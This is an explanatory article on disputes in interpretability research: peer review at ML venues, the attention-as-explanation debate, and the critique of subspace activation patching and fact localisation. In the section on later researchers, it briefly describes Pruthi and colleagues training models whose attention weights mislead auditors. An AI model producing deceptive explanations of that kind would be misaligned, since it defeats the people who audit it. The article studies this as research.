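# Critiques and replies in interpretability research: how machine learning venues handle disputed claims

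## What interpretability papers claim and how such claims get published

Interpretability is the area of machine learning research on how to explain what happens inside neural networks. A network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from data during training. Developers design the training, but nobody writes the steps the trained network follows to get from a question to an answer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases the developers do not understand those steps either. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch in which researchers try to recover them, roughly as an engineer might reverse-engineer a compiled program.

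The field has a record of convincing explanations that later turned out to be false. Sharkey and colleagues, nearly thirty researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, write that it has been "regrettably" common to mistake hypotheses for conclusions. Researchers therefore put a fair amount of effort into critiquing each other's papers. The criticised authors sometimes reply, and other people rerun the experiments. To follow these exchanges, readers need to know what the experiments involve and which claims they can support.

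### Activations and what researchers do with them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every part of the model computes a vector, a list of numbers often several hundred or several thousand long. This vector is the part's activation for that input. These parts are arranged in layers. In a typical model, each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

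An activation of d numbers defines a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector v of length one, and the projection of an activation a onto it, p = v·a, measures how far a extends in that direction. A subspace contains every point reachable by combining some chosen directions. Researchers care about directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores a concept such as "this text is in French" as a direction, with a larger projection when the concept is more strongly present. Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak version of the hypothesis, which covers some concepts, from a strong version, which covers all of them and has already failed for some models.

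A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations. They collect texts, label each one for the concept (for example, French or not), record the activations and fit the classifier. If the classifier is linear, its weights give a direction for the concept. High accuracy shows that information about the concept is present in the activations, but the model may never use it.

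Activation patching is an experiment that tests whether a model uses a particular component's activation to produce its output. Makelov, Lange and colleagues explain it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024) with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find which component supplies this fact, a researcher runs the model on that sentence and stores the activation of one candidate. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the same component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

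The same operation works on a single direction. Call the Eiffel Tower sentence A and the Colosseum sentence B. The researcher moves B's activation along v until its projection equals A's, and leaves everything at right angles to v alone:

patched a_B = a_B + (p_A − p_B) v

In two dimensions, with v = (1, 0), a_A = (3, 1) and a_B = (−2, 5), the projections are 3 and −2, and the patched activation is (3, 5). Its first coordinate comes from A and its second from B. Makelov and colleagues asked whether success with such a patch shows that the model itself uses the direction, and others then disputed the question.

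Steering also changes activations while the model runs, but researchers choose the size of the change. They usually add a multiple of a concept's direction and check whether the output moves towards that concept.

With probes and steering, the researcher has to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. The motive is a second hypothesis, superposition, on which a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, provided that each concept is present only rarely. For an activation x, the autoencoder first computes a non-negative number z for each of its m units, called latents, and then a reconstruction of x:

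x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here d₁ is the direction that latent 1 writes, and so on, and b is a constant vector. In the standard version, training adjusts the whole thing to make the following loss small on average:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty without making more latents zero, by making each z smaller and each d longer. Neither term measures what a direction means or whether the model relies on it. People label each latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active.

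The reconstruction is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

### Four kinds of claim

Some papers claim that a method finds real structure, for example that the latents of a sparse autoencoder are the units in which a model represents text. According to Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the latents in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model, and that latents from the larger one broke down into combinations of latents from the smaller one. The first finding is compatible with a fixed set of units, only some of which the smaller autoencoder finds,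 but the second is harder to reconcile with the idea that latents are basic units.

A narrower claim is that a component causes a behaviour. For example, when a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the language model GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced the signal that keeps it from repeating "John" to four attention heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching and ablation (deleting an activation, for instance by setting it to zero) are the natural tests of such a claim.

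A claim that a mechanism explains a behaviour needs more evidence because it describes a procedure. For example, researchers found that a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms. The model represents numbers as waves of several frequencies, whereas a person would add and carry. An explanation of this kind must correctly identify both the parts and the steps, and an experiment showing that one part matters is usually consistent with several procedures.

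Finally, a paper may claim that a tool is useful. For example, Marks and colleagues (2024) showed that an interpretability tool could help people debug a classifier in a toy task. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the highest standard for such a claim is a fair comparison with relevant baselines (simpler or already known methods) on real tasks that are not cherry-picked. Orgad, Barez and colleagues go further in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), where they argue that the field should judge its findings by the concrete decisions they make possible outside interpretability research. Usefulness is largely independent of the other claims, since a tool can work even if the theory behind it is wrong, and a correct account of a mechanism may have no practical use.

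Many disputes begin when a paper has evidence for one of these claims but states another as its conclusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If a probe on one layer predicts whether a chat model will refuse a harmful request, this shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the layer's activations and the refusal. If a researcher then changes those activations and the model starts to refuse, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

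Lin and Liu tried to measure how common this slippage is. They checked whether ten well-known papers used a good test score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. Five papers did so outright and three did so with caveats. The other two did not, and both were about how methods fail. Lin and Liu picked the ten by hand, and a single person coded them, so the figures are weak evidence about the field at large. Their follow-up on 30 papers reported that none has a section on such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen one.

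### Why the claims are hard to check

In most of machine learning, researchers can check a model's outputs against known correct answers, such as a person's record that a photograph shows a cat. There are usually no known correct answers for checking claims about what happens inside a trained network.

It is not obvious what an answer key for explanations would contain. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from those that drive the model's prediction, and most work on evaluating explanations concerns the latter. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The correct explanation of such a model is that it looks at the fingers, though most people would find it more plausible that it looks at the fins.

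Researchers can get around this problem by building networks whose workings are known in advance. They set the weights by hand, or compile a simple program into weights, and then check whether a method recovers the program. Khan, Kohli and colleagues assembled 84 partly synthetic circuits of this general sort, with 163 annotated components, for *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Failing such a test is stronger evidence against a method than passing is in its favor, because a network built to be understood may be tidier than one produced by ordinary training.

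Several explanations may fit an ordinary network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes part of this to overdetermination, where more than one pathway in a network is enough to produce the same behaviour. If a researcher removes a component and the output stays the same, the component may have been idle, or it may have been producing the behaviour until a backup took over. The experiment looks identical in both cases. The paper also collects reports of methods that return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

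The scores that researchers use when they don't know the correct answer can fail too. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested common scores for explanations of single neurons. They made massive changes to the concept labels, which should have made the scores much worse, but many of the scores did not change.

### From preprint to proceedings

An interpretability paper usually appears first as a preprint, a manuscript that its authors post on a public server such as arXiv without peer review. Researchers then submit most of these papers to a conference. Machine learning conferences publish full papers after review and carry much of the prestige that journals have in other sciences.

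The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has a typical pace. For the 2027 meeting, papers were due on 25 September 2026 and reviews on 5 November. Authors and reviewers then had until 18 November to discuss them, and decisions are due on 16 December. The process takes just under twelve weeks from submission to decision, and authors have about two of those weeks to respond. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) took twenty weeks in 2026, from 6 May to 24 September.

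Both conferences review papers on the website OpenReview. Under ICLR's author guidelines, reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names, although a signed preprint may already be online. The reviews are public. During the discussion, authors can post responses and upload revised versions, and any logged-in member of the public can comment under their own name. The reviewers then confer in private with an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers. If a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final text, called the camera-ready version, for the proceedings, the permanent collection of that year's papers.

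A single work can therefore exist in several versions. A footnote on the first page of the conference paper by Makelov and colleagues gives the address of a "full version" on arXiv. Later papers cite the work under different years, 2023 in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and 2024 in Lin and Liu. Anyone disputing a sentence in such a paper has to say which version it comes from. Some influential work never goes through this process. Lin and Liu's ten papers include two on sparse autoencoders from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series that the AI company Anthropic publishes on its own website.

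A journal differs from a conference mainly in having long-serving editors. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) takes submissions all year. According to its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor does roughly what an area chair does at a conference, but for a renewable two-year term, under three editors-in-chief who can serve up to five years. Someone who finds a fault in a paper two years after publication therefore still has editors to contact. The first criterion in TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* is whether the evidence supports the claims. If it doesn't, authors can run more experiments or reduce their claims, which suits a field with so much trouble over wording.

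The conference and journal routes are less separate than they were. NeurIPS (2026) has given 88 journal papers a place at this December's meeting, 64 of them from TMLR. A newer publication, the Alignment Journal, has a standing board of eight senior editors and accepts only work already available as a preprint.

### Critiques, replies, replications and corrections

A critique is a paper or post whose main purpose is to challenge a published claim or method. A reply answers a critique and may come from the criticised authors or anyone else. A replication is a new test of a published claim. A replication that uses the original code and data mostly checks that the reported numbers follow from them, while one that uses new code and data also checks whether the claim holds beyond the first experiment. All of these are separate publications, and readers of the original paper may never learn that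 they exist.

Corrections are attached to the original paper. The ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, defines the usual forms in *Requesting Corrections* (2025). An erratum is a short notice of errors to be read alongside the paper, while a revision is a corrected version that can be read in its place. A retraction is for a paper with serious, unrecoverable errors that drastically affect its findings. The text stays online with "RETRACTED" across every page. The Anthology removes papers outright only in rare ethical or legal cases, such as plagiarism. Retraction need not imply wrongdoing, and TMLR's policy expressly covers findings that are unreliable because of honest error.

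A critique can succeed without leading to any of these notices. If researchers ran a patching experiment properly and reported its numbers correctly, there is nothing for an erratum to correct, even if a later paper shows that the numbers do not support the conclusion.

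## Agreeing on the disputed claim: whether attention weights explain a prediction

When critics accept a paper's numbers but reject its conclusion, the two sides first have to agree on what the conclusion means. In the 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction, much of the disagreement was about the meaning of "explanation".

An attention layer combines the vectors that a network has computed for the words of a text into a weighted average. The attention weights are the weights in that average. They are positive and sum to one, and the network computes new ones for each text. Researchers often shaded the heavily weighted words of a text in a heatmap and presented those words as the reason for the network's prediction.

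### The critique

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged this practice, which Wallace had followed in an earlier paper. They reasoned that if attention weights show why a model made a prediction, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Their main models were bidirectional LSTMs, a kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. For each word t the LSTM computes a vector h_t, which also depends on the surrounding words. On a yes-or-no task, the predicted probability is then

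ŷ = σ(θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T))

where the α's are the attention weights, θ is a learned vector, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Jain and Wallace used ten datasets. Seven were two-way classification tasks on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital notes, two involved answering questions, and one involved judging whether one sentence follows from another.

In their first experiment, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on posts about baseball to 0.47 on hospital notes of patients without diabetes. On IMDb film reviews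 it was 0.37. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the range rose to 0.48–0.84. They acknowledged that unimportant words add noise to τ. But that noise should also have weakened the match between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

In the second experiment, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the difference was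 close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was patients with diabetes, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

This can happen because the input to σ is a weighted average of the values θ·h_t, and these values may be nearly equal if the LSTM has already mixed information from the whole review into every h_t. Suppose they are −4.2, −4.0 and −3.9 for a three-word text. Then every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.015 and 0.020, whichever word the heatmap highlights.

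### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiment convincing and raised two objections to the second experiment. First, they argued that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because the layer that computes them is trained together with it. Jain and Wallace had overwritten that layer's output one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. Second, they argued that finding another set of weights does not make the original set wrong, since attention could provide one explanation without providing the only one.

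Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests with the same kind of LSTM, starting with six of the classification datasets. In the first test, they trained models whose attention weights were all equal. If such a model does as well as the ordinary one, there is little reason to consult the ordinary model's weights. On the two news datasets, equal weights lowered F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01, so they dropped both. They kept SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, as a borderline case.

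In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights vary across eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights barely changed on SST but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for the same patients.

The third test used a small network, an MLP, that sees each word without its neighbours and averages the words using weights taken from elsewhere. On all four remaining datasets, the network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself.

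Finally, they trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. For each text, training reduced

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original model. TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Unlike the search by Jain and Wallace, this requires one set of parameters to produce the weights for every text.

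The adversaries matched the original F1 scores with average divergences between 0.41 and 0.51. Near the maximum divergence of 0.69, F1 fell only from 0.906 to 0.888 on IMDb, but from 0.779 to 0.645 on diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tried adversarial weights in the small network, and the last column shows the results.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | MLP, equal weights | MLP, own weights | MLP, LSTM's weights | MLP, adversary's weights |
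|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

Wiegreffe and Pinter took the last two columns as evidence that ordinary training gives attention weights some information about which words matter. That seems right, but it is a weaker defence of heatmaps than it looks. The IMDb adversary whose weights were poor guides still scored 0.905 on its own predictions, so an LSTM can evidently predict well while giving most weight to words that are uninformative by themselves. The experiment with the small network therefore tests whether the weights pick out informative words, not whether the LSTM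 relied on those words.

### Facts and definitions

By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Attention correlated weakly with the other measures, and very different weights could give nearly the same predictions. They still disagreed about how easy such weights are to find, but the experiments with the trained adversary largely settled that question. Wiegreffe and Pinter called the effect in the earlier experiment "a considerable exaggeration", but their own curves for most datasets showed that attention was fairly easy to manipulate. They said this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

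The rest of the dispute was about definitions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and a plausible explanation as one that people find convincing. It describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighting would help them trust the model at the right times, but they would learn nothing from it about how the model works.

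Jain and Wallace were writing about faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model's computation. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers use "explanation" for a plausible account that may not match the computation. Under that definition, a second heatmap doesn't count against the first, and the natural test is to ask people whether the account is plausible, which neither paper did. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that looking for alternative weights was reasonable under the stricter definition, which requires faithfulness.

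Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their argument on Medium, before their reply reached a conference, and Jain answered there. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) summarise that answer in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*. Jain conceded that the original paper's assumption of faithfulness was not clear enough, and agreed that the thing to study is the attention layer as a whole, but asked why, in that case, papers show heatmaps for a handful of examples. Jain also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention shows which one the model used. Jain and Wallace's revised preprint now includes both main objections in its list of limitations: the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and several plausible explanations may exist.

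Jacovi and Goldberg found that the two papers' experiments also differ in their assumptions. Jain and Wallace's experiment relies on the assumption that a model must reason similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so its explanations should be similar too. The trained adversary depends more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result. Even with better experimental controls, the adversary and the original model may work differently, in which case both sets of attention weights could be faithful.

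### How later researchers judged it

Pruthi and colleagues took a third position in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019). They agreed that nobody would rely on weights a model never produces, but they trained models whose actual weights could mislead an auditor. This worry is more practical than Jain and Wallace's because the misleading weights come from the model in use.

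*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the papers that followed and found support for both sides, depending on the task. Serrano and Smith had found that removing the words attention ranks highest changes a model's decision less often than removing those that gradients rank highest. Vashishth and colleagues argued that in tasks with a single input text, such as sentiment classification, the weights act as a simple gate and do not explain the model's reasoning. However, studies of transformers found attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations. This is evidence about how the model works as a whole, but not about why it made a particular prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still described the debate as inconclusive, with no definitive theoretical support for either side.

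The original authors came to hold fairly similar views. All four wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), on a method that selects part of a text, for instance by its attention weights, and then classifies from the selection. Jain and Wiegreffe gave a talk at a 2023 workshop. According to NLP News' *The Big Picture of AI Research*, the organisers had asked researchers with conflicting papers to prepare talks together. The two agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, but that no answer fits every case. They also thought attention was no longer very useful for explaining single predictions. They estimated that a transformer with 13 billion parameters produces about 160,000 attention patterns for a text of 100 tokens.

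Few people now use single-layer attention on an LSTM, so the 2019 experiments are mostly of historical interest. But *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that people still use attention weights to debug and analyse models, and whether those weights are faithful remains an open question for transformers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention, removed the rest, and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random set of the same size. For Llama-3.2 on an inference task, the high-attention tokens did better than the random sets 86.4% of the time when the other tokens were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time when they were replaced with tokens from other examples. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both figures were about 77%. Because the result can depend this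 much on how tokens are removed, it is hard to draw a general conclusion about attention.

Basu and Chakraborty also detected no correlation between faithfulness and overlap with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. This is some evidence that plausibility is a poor proxy for faithfulness, though they tested only three models and one task and could have missed a small correlation.

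Other researchers intervene on attention directly. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%, but the predictions of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve. They conclude that average attention mostly describes a model and does not control its behaviour. However, they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, whereas the predictions failed to improve at distances of 40 to 90, where the increase may have been too weak to help.

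### Restating a claim so that a result could refute it

The exchange suggests a procedure for anyone about to dispute an interpretability claim:

1. Copy out the sentence in dispute and note which version of the paper it comes from.

2. Decide whether it claims faithfulness or plausibility. People can judge plausibility. For faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement at all, since people who could already see how the model reasons would not need the explanation.

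3. Replace the contested word with a predicted result. "Attention explains the prediction" might become "deleting the words with the highest attention weights changes the prediction more than deleting equally many random words". Specify the intervention exactly, because deleting and replacing words can give opposite answers.

4. Name the model and the task, and say in what share of cases the prediction should hold. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a single counterexample can defeat almost any method if the claim is that it is always faithful, so such a refutation teaches little.

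5. Before running anything, choose the comparison and the threshold. If the claim is about how much attention weights differ, find out how much they differ between training runs.

6. Show the new wording to the people who made the claim. If they meant something else, it is much cheaper to learn this before the experiment.

For the LSTMs of 2019, one version of the claim could be that in at least 80% of IMDb test reviews, deleting the five words with the highest attention weights changes the predicted probability more than deleting five random words does. If the true figure is 60%, the claim is false, even if readers find the heatmaps convincing.

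## Showing that a method can mislead: the critique of subspace activation patching

The attention dispute was largely about what a claim meant. Critics can also accept a claim's wording and challenge the test behind it, by finding a case where the test is positive but the claim is probably false. Makelov and colleagues did this for subspace patching in a forum post and a preprint in 2023, and in a shorter version at ICLR in 2024. By then, Atticus Geiger, first author of the paper that introduced the main method they criticised, had joined them.

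That method is distributed alignment search (DAS). Suppose a researcher thinks that a model uses a single direction in some layer to keep track of which of two names came first in a sentence. Because there are far too many directions to try them all, DAS starts with an arbitrary one, patches along it, and adjusts it by gradient descent until the patch changes the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS can produce a working direction even in a layer that seems to play no part in the task. So even if a direction also works on new sentences, that does not by itself show that the model stores the order of the names along that direction.

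### How an unused direction can pass the test

Patching from A into B along v adds (p_A − p_B) v to B's activation a_B, where p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations onto v. This can change the output only if the projections differ and later parts of the network respond to a change along v. Both conditions hold if the model really uses v to carry the information.

The trouble is that v can also get them from two unrelated directions. Let u be a direction along which A and B differ but which every later component ignores. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Let w be a dormant direction, at right angles to u: A and B have the same projection onto it, but it would affect the output if something changed it. Now patch along the mixture v = (u + w)/√2, and write D for the difference between A's and B's projections onto u. Since w contributes no difference,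 p_A − p_B = D/√2, and the patched activation is

a_B + (D/2)(u + w)

The size of the patch depends on how much the two inputs differ along u, but later components respond only to the resulting change along w. Patching either direction alone would not work, because later components ignore u and the two inputs have the same component along w. If v makes an angle α with u, the change along w is D sin α cos α, so the effect is strongest at 45 degrees, where v mixes u and w equally.

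A tiny network that simply returns its input shows the arithmetic. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and it computes the output with the weights (0, 2, 1):

0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The first unit copies the input but has an output weight of zero. The second has an output weight of 2 but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third unit alone and gives

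(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The two patches are equally good judged by the output, but the second works through a unit that is otherwise zero for every input.

### The experiment on GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real example in a task that Wang and colleagues had studied, in which GPT-2 Small has to supply the name that a sentence has mentioned only once. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 keep the model from repeating the other name. The information they write to the residual stream at the last token is mostly the position of the name to ignore, first or second. The name mover heads in layers 9 to 11 read this information, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the two groups of heads, contributes little, so a direction there that appears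 to carry the position would be suspicious.

Each patch used two prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". If the patch transfers the position, the model should answer "John" instead of "Mary".

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions, one in the 3,072 hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They computed a third without DAS, as the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the attention of three name mover heads from one name to the other. They trained DAS on several hundred pairs of sentences and tested it on different names, objects and places in a new sentence template.

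Their main score starts from the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the correct name over the wrong one. It averages about 3.3 on this task, or odds of 27 to 1. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is the share of it that a patch removes:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before)

An FLDD of 0% means no change, and above 100% the model tends to give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A negative value means the patch made the right name more likely relative to the wrong one. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches that make the model switch to the wrong name.

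They also split each learned direction into a nullspace part and a rowspace part. The MLP multiplies its 3,072 hidden activations by an output matrix W to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. W therefore maps at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, and these form its nullspace. The directions at right angles to the nullspace form the rowspace. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so there they used the directions that don't affect where the three name mover heads attend as the nullspace.

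The main results are below. (The caption in the conference proceedings has the FLDD scale the wrong way round.)

| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| – its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
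| – its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| – its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Direction computed from attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching along the learned MLP direction reduces the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer slightly increases it. On a sentence with a logit difference of 3.3, that reduction would cut the odds from 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Most of the effect depends on the direction's nullspace part, which W ignores. Patching that part alone does nothing, but without it the reduction falls to 13.5%. One would expect this of a mixture of u and w. The two parts also have similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, and the nullspace part separates the two name orders much better than the rowspace part does.

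The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when its nullspace component is removed. Its cosine similarity with the direction computed from attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The only heads whose output along it depends on the order of the names are those in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues had identified.

The suspicious patch has an interchange accuracy of only 4.2%, so one could object that it barely works. Makelov and colleagues answer that four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading, so patching any one component would rarely change the answer, but patching three with an effect this large would. This is a fair defence of FLDD as the main score, though it also means that the MLP patch seldom misled anyone who looked only at the model's answers.

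They ran two further controls. In the first, they replaced the single MLP direction with a learned subspace of 100 dimensions. This raised FLDD to 62%, but FLDD dropped to 17% when they patched the nullspace and rowspace parts separately, which breaks the link between u and w. In the second, they ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change caused by its patch to the real layer's output. The resulting direction had an even larger effect than the one from the trained MLP. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect must come from the layer's position in the network.

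The main reason to think the problem is common is that when two components communicate through the residual stream, every MLP between them also receives the information. The MLP's hidden activations usually preserve it, which provides u, and its output matrix can write to nearly any direction in the residual stream, which provides w. Makelov and colleagues support both steps with measurements, but they demonstrated the full effect on only two tasks.

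### Where a model stores a fact and where researchers can edit it

The second task was factual recall, where earlier papers already disagreed. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three runs. In the first, they run the model on a prompt and save its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually stops the model from answering correctly. In the third, they repeat the noisy run while restoring some of the saved activations, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

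Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token.

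They tested the idea by editing. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes the output matrix of one MLP to

W′ = W + c bᵀ

Let k be the hidden activation that represents the Space Needle, and t a layer output that would make the model output "Paris". ROME sets c = t − Wk and chooses b so that b·k = 1 and the edit disturbs other inputs as little as possible. The edited layer then maps k to Wk + c = t. The edits worked well, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that middle MLPs store facts.

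Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it got right. Their rewrite score measures how far an edit raises the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The editing method ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its default, and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

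When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three more editing methods and other problems, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model answer correctly from a noisy prompt. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation unexplained, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points.

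In their view, tracing shows where information is present when the model runs normally, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer, so they did not conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. The later results undermine the use of a successful edit as evidence of where the fact was stored.

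That left open how an edit can work in a layer that does not hold the fact, which dormant directions may explain. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knows and used DAS to find MLP directions that make the model swap one fact for the other, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches had a strong effect, but it disappeared when they kept only the rowspace part of the direction, and patching a whole MLP layer did almost nothing. The difference between the activations for the two subjects in a pair lay mostly along the part of the direction that W maps to zero, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, compared with 0.4 for the rowspace part.

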